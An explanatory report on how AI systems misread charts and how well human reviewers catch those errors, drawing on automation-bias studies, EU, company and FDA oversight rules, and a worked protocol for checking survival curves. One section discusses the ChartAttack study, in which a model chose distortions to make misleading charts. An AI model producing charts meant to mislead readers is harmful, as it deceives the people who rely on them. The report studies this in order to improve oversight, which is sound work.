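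After a small model was trained on examples to resist misleading charts, its accuracy on them rose from 41.7 to 52.2 per cent, but its accuracy on correct charts from the same collection fell from 76.6 to 65.8 per cent. Since most charts are sound, this training could easily do more harm than good.

### What does AI add?

People made misleading charts long before language models existed. Darrell Huff and Irving Geis published *How to Lie with Statistics* in 1954, and Tonglet and colleagues cite experiments from 2015 onwards in which misleading designs changed people's answers. Anyone with a spreadsheet can truncate a chart's axis in a few seconds.

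*ChartAttack* contains evidence that the model's skill added little. The researchers compared the distortions it chose with ones a simple program picked at random. ChartAttack's charts lowered one reader model's accuracy by 25.3 points, and the random ones lowered it by 22.7. ChartAttack's charts were not unusually effective on people either. They lowered people's accuracy by 16 points, compared with about 40 for the misleading charts in CALVI and CHARTOM, two tests written by researchers. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it gives no sign that models are better than people at misleading readers with charts.

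Models could still make deception cheaper by letting a campaign produce thousands of charts, each aimed at a particular audience or question, without paying a designer. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues warn of this, but they measured accuracy rather than cost or circulation. One chart shared by a well-known politician might do more damage than thousands that nobody sees, so producing more charts would not necessarily mislead more people.

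AI makes a clearer difference for people who read charts. When a chart's design misleads both the reader and a chatbot, the chatbot seems to offer a second opinion, although both readings come from the same distorted chart.

ChartAttack excluded misleading titles and annotations, but a user who wants to mislead readers can still pair a sound chart with a slanted summary. The user can ask an AI system for several versions of the summary in seconds and publish the most persuasive one.

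## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch many of the errors AI systems make when reading data, but they miss many too. In the studies closest to chart reading, people caught about four in five simple errors in a table, about half of a computer's wrong readings of heart traces, and fewer than a third of the errors they could spot only by knowing a rule.

A reviewer who accepts an AI's wrong reading of a difficult chart isn't necessarily showing automation bias, because they might have misread it just as badly alone. Measuring the bias requires a comparison group that never saw the AI's answer, and several well-known studies don't have one.

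### Checking figures against a table

The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment on a task much like checking a chart summary. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers use tables from company reports to judge whether greenhouse gas figures were correct. Each table came with a figure in a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

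Workers saw ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure:

| Error | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong or swapped digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A value that broke a rule about what counts | 31% |

The first two are reading errors. The third is nearer to an interpretation error, because the number is in the table but the description of what it measures is wrong. For example, one rule required figures to cover the whole company, and most workers missed the error even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The 31 per cent probably comes from a single table, though, so a different rule could have given a very different result.

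Overall, workers judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. Someone who called all seven figures wrong would have scored 57 per cent.

Every worker saw the supposed AI answer, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors they would have made alone. Differences between workers give some indirect evidence of automation bias. Among the 1,230 who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate but also rejected more correct figures.

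Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning about extra effort. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 for the others. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a correct figure.

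### How much does the AI's answer change people's judgment?

One trial with heart traces has the missing comparison. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, describe how Tsai and colleagues had hospital doctors in training interpret two equally difficult sets of traces, one with the computer's reading and one without. These are the shares they interpreted correctly:

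| | Without the computer's reading | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Traces the computer read correctly | 53% | 68% |
| Traces the computer misread | 57% | 48% |

Seeing a wrong computer reading lowered the doctors' accuracy by nine percentage points. But they got 43 per cent of those traces wrong without seeing any computer reading, so the computer accounts for a fairly small part of their mistakes.

Correct computer readings raised the doctors' accuracy by 15 points, and incorrect ones lowered it by 9. If *p* is the share of traces the computer reads correctly, its help breaks even when 15*p* = 9(1 − *p*), or *p* = 37.5 per cent. Any computer more accurate than that would improve these doctors' results on average, even though it sometimes misled them. A tool can therefore be useful despite automation bias, which mainly affects the patients whose traces the computer misreads.

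Some people are also harder to sway than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

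On the easier images, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, counting trials in which the AI's advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent.

The paper suggests that military training explains the gap. Timing may be another reason, because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI mistakes familiar to most people. The cadets were also about as reluctant to change their answers for a human analyst as for an AI, so they may have had more confidence in their own judgment.

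The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than overreliance. This figure is probably much too high. Only about half of the advice was correct, so both groups would have had to reject nearly all of the correct advice. Yet the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice must often have matched what they already thought. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and they seem to have counted those who were right from the start as rejecting it.

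### When more checking brings more confidence

Reviewers don't always catch a wrong answer, even with extra time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, now long obsolete, and knew that its answers were usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes.

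Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence in the correct answers rose more. In the second round of the study, a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim in an answer may have made participants surer of its conclusion.

The freelancers were right 73 to 74 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but a good researcher may do better without seeing an answer first.

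### Doctors reading heart traces at work

For their own study, Lindow and colleagues collected 988 heart traces from ordinary practice at health centres in one Swedish region in 2016. The software had labelled all of them as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two disorders of the heart's rhythm. Specialists reread the traces and found that 89 of the labels were wrong. In 77 of those cases, the patient's records included the family doctor's interpretation. The doctor had corrected the software in 41 cases and accepted its mistake in the other 36, or 47 per cent.

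Twelve patients unnecessarily started taking anticoagulants, which are drugs that reduce clotting. The records show no major bleeding among them. These cases are much closer to documented harm than any chart benchmark, because a computer misread a line chart, a doctor relied on the reading and a patient received the wrong treatment.

The software was a specialised program, much older than today's vision-language models, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs. The findings on how well doctors caught its errors are more likely to apply to newer systems. Some of the mistakes were hard to see, such as when a moving leg produced waves like those of atrial flutter. Lindow and colleagues cite two hospital studies in which doctors corrected 76 and 85 per cent of such errors, which suggests that practice at reading traces makes a large difference.

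### People checking an AI's data analysis

Business users face a similar task when a chatbot analyses a spreadsheet for them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested ten marketing and sales professionals who worked with data but had no professional experience of programming or data science. They read eight analyses that Llama 3.1, an older open model, had produced of a television company's sales. Each analysis came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes. The participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and list its faults, and the three who did best earned a bonus.

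Even so, the group didn't reliably catch any of the flaws, and some of the serious ones went unnoticed. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed, although spotting the error took no technical knowledge.

Participants were worse at noticing what an analysis left out. One task asked why sales peaked on certain dates, and the AI ignored holidays. Most participants missed this, although marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales. A reviewer who reads an analysis from top to bottom checks what it contains and can easily miss an omission.

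The study had only ten participants, and they saw a description of each analysis rather than the code or a chart. Some of the flaws are also matters of opinion, since any analysis could include more. But Virk and Liu had made the participants more suspicious than most office workers would be, so ordinary users may well do worse.

Specialists check differently. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. All ten went back to images to check its work, for example by laying the AI's cell boundaries over the original picture to see whether they matched.

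Checking the results took some effort. Claude Science produced 75 charts and other visuals, none of them interactive, and four of the biologists left it a total of 17 times to inspect data or results in a separate image viewer. One of them took 24 minutes to get a working view after the first failed attempt. Hugie and colleagues didn't count how many errors the biologists missed, so their study is better evidence of how much effort a thorough check takes than of how well it works.

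### Do experts do better on their own work?

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from studies whose participants had little reason to care about the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks outside their jobs.

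Three studies tested experts on realistic tasks from their own work and found much weaker bias. The four studies without the bias had also used experts in this way. (The groups that reported it add up to ten rather than nine, so the survey contains a counting mistake.)

This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to analysts or doctors. The comparison is indirect, because the studies also differed in their tasks, AI systems and case difficulty. A study may also find no bias because it was too small to detect it. A stronger test would give experts and online workers the same cases with the same wrong answers.

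The Swedish family doctors accepted nearly half of the wrong labels, even though they were doing their own work. But reading heart traces is a small part of a family doctor's job, so expertise in the particular task may matter more than a professional title.

A study of 27 radiologists supports this, but also shows the limits of expertise. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from about 80 to 20 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent for very experienced ones. Such a high error rate after a perfect start would be unusual in practice, and the radiologists knew they were in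 a study.

Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had used a chatbot's assessments from the notes of those who hadn't, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot. The comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

### Why chart errors are hard to catch

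A faulty chart summary usually gets most details right. Suppose a model describes the library chart like this: "Northgate rose from 40,000 visits to 80,000 while Riverside fell from 70,000 to 62,000, and Northgate overtook Riverside in 2022." A reviewer who checks the four numbers will find them all correct. The claim about overtaking is false, because Riverside still had 66,000 visits in 2022 and Northgate had 60,000. If reviewers become more confident with each detail they confirm, as the freelancers seem to have done, the four correct numbers could make them less likely to check that claim.

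To catch the error, a reviewer has to go back to the lines and find where they cross. Fully checking a summary with ten readings means reading the chart again, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to a computer more as its output becomes harder to check. An unlabelled line on a crowded chart is harder to check than a number in a table, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors in charts than the roughly 80 per cent of simple slips they caught in the emissions tables.

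The reviewer may also make the same mistake as the model. Looking at the chart helps with an ordinary misreading because the chart contradicts the summary, but a truncated axis can make the chart seem to support a false summary. For example, the reviewer sees that one bar is twice as tall as the other and approves the claim that sales doubled. People answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on two of the tests of misleading charts, so reviewers won't reliably notice when a chart is misleading.

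How many of a model's errors a reviewer catches depends largely on whether the same charts mislead them both, as it does when two models check each other. Suppose a model misreads 30 out of 100 misleading charts and a reviewer working alone would misread 50. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer will miss half of the model's errors, or 15. If the 30 charts the model misreads are all among the 50 the reviewer would misread, the reviewer will miss all 30 errors.

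No study has measured how often reviewers of AI chart summaries make the same errors as the AI, but Hugie and colleagues report a related result from an experiment with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. They gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it agreed with their own initial error. When an AI repeats a person's mistake, the agreement seems like independent confirmation, so the person has little reason to look again.

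### How many errors get past a reviewer?

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 chart readings, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors and misses the other 40. The reviewer also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 900 correct readings, or 45, and approves the remaining 855. Of the 895 approved readings, 40 are wrong, or about 4.5 per cent.

Now suppose all the charts have distorted axes and the reviewer catches only 20 per cent of the errors, with everything else unchanged:

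| | Ordinary charts | Distorted charts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 20 |
| Errors approved | 40 | 80 |
| Correct readings approved | 855 | 855 |
| Share of approved readings that are wrong | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Share of the reviewer's flags that are right | 57% | 31% |

Human review cuts the error rate by more than half for ordinary charts, but only from 10 to 8.6 per cent for distorted ones. Every approved reading of either kind of chart comes with the same assurance that a person has checked it.

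The reviewer would have to catch at least 92 of the 100 errors to bring the error rate among approved readings below 1 per cent. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught less than 92 per cent even of the wrong digits.

Each error caught also takes more reviewing time as the catch rate falls. Those workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that speed, checking 1,000 readings would take a little over 13 hours, or about 13 minutes for each error caught on the ordinary charts and 40 minutes on the distorted ones.

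A more accurate model would help more than a better reviewer in this case. If only 10 of the 1,000 readings were wrong, the same reviewer would miss four errors instead of 40. The catch rate might fall below 60 per cent, because reviewers who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. But even at a catch rate of 20 per cent, the reviewer would miss only eight errors.

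### What helps reviewers, and what does it cost?

Reviewers can read the chart themselves before they see the model's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which showing a recommendation first made people rely on it more, while forming their own view first led to more accurate decisions. A reviewer could write down the chart's trend and two or three key values, then compare them with the model's answer.

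Redoing part of the model's job may take the reviewer less extra time than it seems. The abstract of an experiment on heart traces, reposted by the AI company OwnYourAI, reports that clinicians were fastest when they looked at the trace alone before receiving the computer's help. They also felt more competent and secure.

Making a judgment before seeing the model's answer helps only if that judgment is sound. The freelancers also recorded an initial view of each question, but most knew little about surgery or Lojban and had no strong reason to stick to that view. Judging first also fails when the reviewer and the model make the same mistake, as happened with the pathologists. On a chart with a truncated axis, a reviewer should read the axis labels and write down the values before judging the trend by eye.

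Reading arguments for both possible answers can also help people catch errors. In Recchia and colleagues' other experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with an old OpenAI model, and half of them first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. Those people did better on the questions the model got wrong. But they were no more accurate overall, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. The method is probably most useful where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

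The layout of an answer also matters. When Virk and Liu rewrote the AI's analyses as clearly separated steps, eight out of nine new participants noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five out of ten before. Adding two alternatives to each step lowered this to four out of nine, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and made the simple mistake harder to notice. But on four other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The steps take little effort to add, but they clearly helped with only one fairly obvious flaw.

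A model could also mark the points it read on a chart, so that the reviewer can see at once whether it followed the wrong line. In the experiment that OwnYourAI reposted, markings on the trace improved accuracy more than the other kinds of help did. But people may look only at what the computer has marked. Ziadeh and Knoche warn of this risk with images and text, and on a chart it would make omissions even harder to notice.

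Specialists can catch errors that a general reviewer misses. In all nine cases where the Swedish family doctors asked a cardiologist about a misread trace, the cardiologist read it correctly. But the doctors presumably asked because they already had doubts, and a specialist can't correct a reading that the first reviewer approves without consulting one.

Explanations from the AI are a less promising remedy, because they can make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent without explanations and 63.9 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. In a study of skin conditions described by DHInsights, explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 per cent when the AI was wrong. A list of the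 values the model read from a chart would probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph defending the conclusion, because the reviewer can compare the values with the chart.

Bonuses for accuracy haven't clearly helped either. Beck and colleagues offered one to the most accurate tenth of their workers, and it made no meaningful difference. That bonus was only 75 pence, but Recchia and colleagues offered six pounds in the experiment with 192 people and also found no clear effect. Paying reviewers to try harder won't help much if they miss errors because they can't see them.

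General training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors could choose whether to consult a chatbot. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors whose chatbot gave wrong advice on three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who got only correct advice. Part of that gap is the loss of good advice on three cases, since the trial had no group without the chatbot.

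Some measures work but are unpopular. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which prompts that made people think harder reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice. Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. An organisation that chooses review software by staff preference could therefore end up with the version that helps reviewers catch the fewest errors.

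## How should review be organised when the stakes are high?

An organisation that relies on human review for high-stakes uses should measure how many errors its reviewers catch, ideally before anyone acts on the AI's output. Most current rules require only that a person be able to check the output and don't set a minimum catch rate.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14, which applies only to systems the law classes as "high-risk". Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

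- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or overrule the output
- stop the system.

Article 14 covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so developers can't assume that everyone will follow the instructions. But its wording on automation bias is fairly weak. Reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness may not be enough. Virk and Liu warned their participants that the AI often made mistakes, and they still missed serious flaws. The article requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and it allows exceptions.

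Whether a tool that reads data is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways an AI system can qualify. One is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. Some medical devices qualify this way, probably including a program sold to interpret heart traces. A general chatbot that a doctor uses for the same purpose probably doesn't, because its developer did not intend it as a medical device.

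The other way an AI system can count as high-risk is if its use is on a list in the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page reproduces the list, which includes credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, deciding who can get public benefits, and emergency patient triage. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. A tool that copied figures from a regional unemployment chart for a benefits office might be exempt for this reason. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that read charts of loan applicants' income to judge their finances would count even if a bank employee made the final decision.

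Neither a newspaper's chart summaries nor a chatbot's answer about a company report would normally fit either description. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation only in May.

The high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

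The rules for products may also change before then. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, reported that none of its members supported largely exempting medical devices and other products from the high-risk rules. However, the final amendment, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, lets the Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies, so a hospital buying a medical AI system today cannot be sure which oversight duties will apply in 2028.

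### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective since 20 November, already prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, insurance and credit without human review, but they don't define adequate review. Under a separate rule, anyone who offers a tool that gives other people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence must appropriately involve a licensed professional.

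Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it or anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have training or experience in the field and the authority to change the recommendation, and remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

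These requirements don't apply to internal research or summaries that are not the final recommendation. Suppose a hospital analyst uses Claude to summarize a chart from a drug trial, and a doctor later reads the summary and recommends a treatment. Because the doctor made the recommendation, Anthropic's rules don't require anyone to check the summary against the chart, so a misread value could still affect the patient's treatment.

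Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that Anthropic's new policy removed journalism from its high-risk list. A news outlet can now publish Claude's description of an unemployment chart without having a qualified reviewer check it, although Anthropic still prohibits spreading misleading information.

Both companies can suspend customers who break the rules, but they would struggle to tell whether a customer's reviewer compared a summary with the chart or just clicked "approve".

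### A rule from American medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses more on what the reviewer can see. Software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that clinicians do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves.

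Reviewers also need time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the agency's view that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. This is sensible, since a doctor who has to act within seconds can't check much. But the agency has not defined "time-critical".

Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify for the exemption, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. A program that reads heart traces is therefore a regulated device however well it explains its answers. A survival chart in a published trial describes a group of patients rather than recording a signal from one, so a tool that reads such charts could probably qualify if it met the other criteria. To meet the fourth criterion, it would presumably have to show the clinician the chart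 and the values it had read. But that criterion concerns what the software is designed to allow, and a clinician with all the necessary information can still miss an error.

### Can a review requirement do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies still help legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person checks every decision. This creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility when the system causes harm.

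Reviewers can be blamed for errors they had little time to catch. Suppose a benefits office gives its staff one minute to check each AI summary of an applicant's income records, and a family loses its benefits because of a misread figure. The file names the official who approved the summary. That official could have overruled the AI but had no control over the time limit or the choice of software. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making a similar point, that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review. Anthropic's policy makes the reviewer responsible for accuracy but does not set a minimum review time.

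Green's claim about people's abilities is well supported as a warning, but review can still be useful. Beck and colleagues' workers caught about four in five simple errors, and the Swedish family doctors corrected just over half of the wrong heart-trace labels in their records. It is harder to show that review requirements lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, because nobody knows what the agencies would have done without the requirements. The question is becoming more important. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

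Making reviewers responsible for errors can also give them a good reason to object to an unreliable tool, though this helps only if their employer listens.

One reply to the criticism is that oversight can work if an organisation has to show that it is effective before using the system. Green also proposes this. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the case was approved. If a trial showed that reviewers caught only 30 per cent of a serious type of error, the agency would have to improve the process or give up the tool.

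Some researchers already face a similar requirement. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) represents Cochrane and three other organisations that guide systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Under the statement, researchers should use AI with human oversight and report any use in which it makes or suggests judgments. They must also demonstrate that AI will not compromise the rigour of their work, according to NYMC's summary in *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*.

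Oversight that works in a trial may not keep working. The developer may update the model, or the organisation may test the process with its keenest staff and then hand the job to people with less time. The organisation therefore has to keep measuring what share of the system's errors reviewers catch once it is in use. A small clinic may not be able to afford this. Clinics could share test results, but one clinic's results may not apply to another.

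### An example: reading survival curves

Suppose a cancer team uses a vision-language model to read survival curves in published trials before its doctors discuss treatments. A Kaplan–Meier curve starts at 100 per cent and drops each time patients die. Each drop multiplies the share still alive by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number who died then and *n* is the number the trial was still following just before. Patients whose follow-up ends early leave *n* but are not added to *d*.

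In this invented trial, 58 per cent of patients on a new drug and 50 per cent of those on standard treatment were alive after 24 months. The model writes: "At 24 months, 62 per cent of patients on the new drug were alive, compared with 50 per cent on standard treatment, so the drug reduced deaths by 24 per cent."

The calculation is correct for the numbers the model extracted, since (50 − 38) / 50 is 24 per cent. But with the true value of 58, the reduction is (50 − 42) / 50, or 16 per cent. Misreading one value by four points made the relative benefit look 1.5 times its true size.

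The team could use six steps to catch such errors. Researchers have tested some of them separately, mostly on other charts or tasks, so we can only infer how well they would work together on survival curves.

| Step | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the source data | Misjudged heights | Data for the wrong outcome, unsupported conclusions | Direct for other charts |
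| Show the values read | Wrong values and labels | Omissions | Direct for heart traces |
| Recompute the claim | Faulty arithmetic, confused measures of risk | Wrong values at the start | Inferred |
| Set a tolerance | Misreadings big enough to matter | Small errors that all lean one way | Inferred |
| Have someone read the chart first | Errors a reviewer might accept after seeing the answer | Errors that the person and the model share | Direct for other tasks |
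| Seed known errors | Weak reviewing | Types of error that nobody seeded | Direct for tables |

### Checking the values and the calculation

The team should first look for the actual survival numbers. The trial's article may give 24-month survival in its text or a table, and some researchers share data on individual patients, which the team can use to recalculate the whole curve. Copying 58 from a table is safer than estimating it from the height of a line. Tartaglini and colleagues found that models answered questions about individual points much better when they had the correct coordinates.

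Someone still has to check that the data describe the right outcome. Many cancer trials report both overall survival and progression-free survival, which counts worsening disease as well as death. A correct number from the wrong table would be easy to miss. In Beck and colleagues' study, most workers missed a figure that broke a rule about what it should cover.

If the team has only the image, the model should list each value it used, with its time and treatment group, and mark the points on the chart. A reviewer could then see that the mark for 62 per cent was above the new drug's line. The best direct evidence for this step is the fairly similar experiment in which markings on heart traces made clinicians more accurate.

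A list of values won't show what the model left out. Many survival charts have a row of numbers underneath showing how many patients the trial was still following at each point. If only five remain and one dies, the curve falls by a fifth, for example from 40 to 32 per cent. A summary that quoted the 40 per cent without the number of remaining patients could make the figure seem more certain than it is, so the team should always ask for that number.

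The next step is to recompute the claim with a calculator or a short program. This wouldn't catch the error in the example, because 62 and 50 do give a 24 per cent reduction. It would catch mistakes like the one Claude Sonnet 4 made when it listed usable internet speeds and then miscounted the countries.

Recomputing can also show whether the model has confused two measures of risk. Trials often report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in two groups are dying at any given time. If this ratio, *h*, stays constant, the survival shares in the two groups are related by this formula:

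survival on the new drug = (survival on standard treatment)^*h*

For the true values, *h* = ln(0.58) / ln(0.50), or about 0.79. The death rate at any time is therefore about 21 per cent lower with the new drug. By 24 months, the share of patients who have died is 16 per cent lower, and survival is eight percentage points higher. All three figures are correct, but a summary that said "21 per cent fewer deaths by 24 months" would be wrong.

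The arithmetic is certain, but the number of errors this step would catch in a real clinic is an inference. No calculation on these values can show whether the trial's patients resembled the person the team is treating.

### Deciding which errors matter

No one can read a printed curve perfectly, so the team needs a tolerance, the largest difference between two readings that it will accept. The tolerance should depend on the decision. Suppose the doctors would consider the new drug only if it improved 24-month survival by at least five points. If each reading can be wrong by up to *e* points, the difference between the groups can be wrong by up to 2*e*. The true difference is eight points, so the readings are certain to show an improvement of at least five points only if 8 − 2*e* is at least 5. This means *e* can be no more than 1.5.

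The team won't know the true difference in advance. If it based the tolerance on the model's difference of 12 points, an error of up to 3.5 points per reading would seem acceptable. It is better to set the tolerance before seeing the model's answer, based on how finely a person can read the chart. One point might be reasonable for a large chart with clear gridlines. The model's reading of 62 would then fail when compared with a correct reading of 58.

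Specialists can set such limits for individual charts, as Garre and colleagues' experts did for 51 benchmark tasks. That doing so leads to better treatment decisions is an inference.

A tolerance can also hide a consistent bias. If the model reads every new drug's curve one point too high, each reading will pass, but a summary of 20 trials will still favour the new drugs. To detect this, the team should record whether each reading is too high or too low and check the average error. A counterfactual audit could then test whether the drug's name affects the reading.

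### Sending doubtful cases to a second reader

Doubtful charts need a person to read them without seeing the model's answer. A chart is doubtful if the lines cross or overlap, if few patients remain, or if an error within the tolerance could change the decision. The team shouldn't rely on the model's stated confidence to pick these charts, because in Yang and colleagues' tests that confidence often hardly changed when the description of the image did.

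The second reader gets the chart and the question, writes down the values and a conclusion, and only then sees the model's answer. Studies cited by Ziadeh and Knoche provide direct evidence that this order helps, but for tasks other than chart reading.

The faulty summary in the example might never reach the second reader, because its two curves are far apart and the chart looks clear. The team should therefore also send the second reader a random sample of the clear-looking charts. If 20 of 100 readings are doubtful and the team adds a tenth of the other 80, the second reader has 28 charts to read. Any one misreading of a clear-looking chart would still have a 90 per cent chance of not reaching the second reader, but the sample would show how common such errors are.

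A second reader can make the same mistake as the model, for example on a chart with a truncated axis. Writing down the axis range before judging the gap between values should help.

### Measuring reviewers with known errors

The last step is to test the reviewers. Someone outside the review team takes correct summaries, puts an error into some of them and mixes them in with the ordinary work. The errors might include a wrong value, swapped treatment groups, a hazard ratio described as a share of deaths, or a missing warning that few patients remained. A coordinator keeps a list of the altered summaries and removes them before they can affect a patient's care. If there is any risk of missing one, the team should use only old cases.

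Beck and colleagues measured their workers in much the same way, and their results are direct evidence that the method can reveal weak spots in how people check tables. We can only infer its value in a clinic, and reviewers who know about the seeded errors may be more careful than usual.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. These are the 95 per cent confidence intervals for two tests with the same result:

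| Seeded errors caught | Catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82–95% |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that reviewers catch at least 95 per cent of errors, the team would need them to catch 59 errors out of 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A small team might need months to collect that many results.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the seeded errors and find *R* real ones, the total number of real errors is about *R*/*c*. With a catch rate of 80 per cent and 12 real errors found, the total is about 15, so reviewers probably missed three. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones. If reviewers catch only half of the real errors, the total is 24 and they missed 12. The seeded errors should therefore copy mistakes the model has made before.

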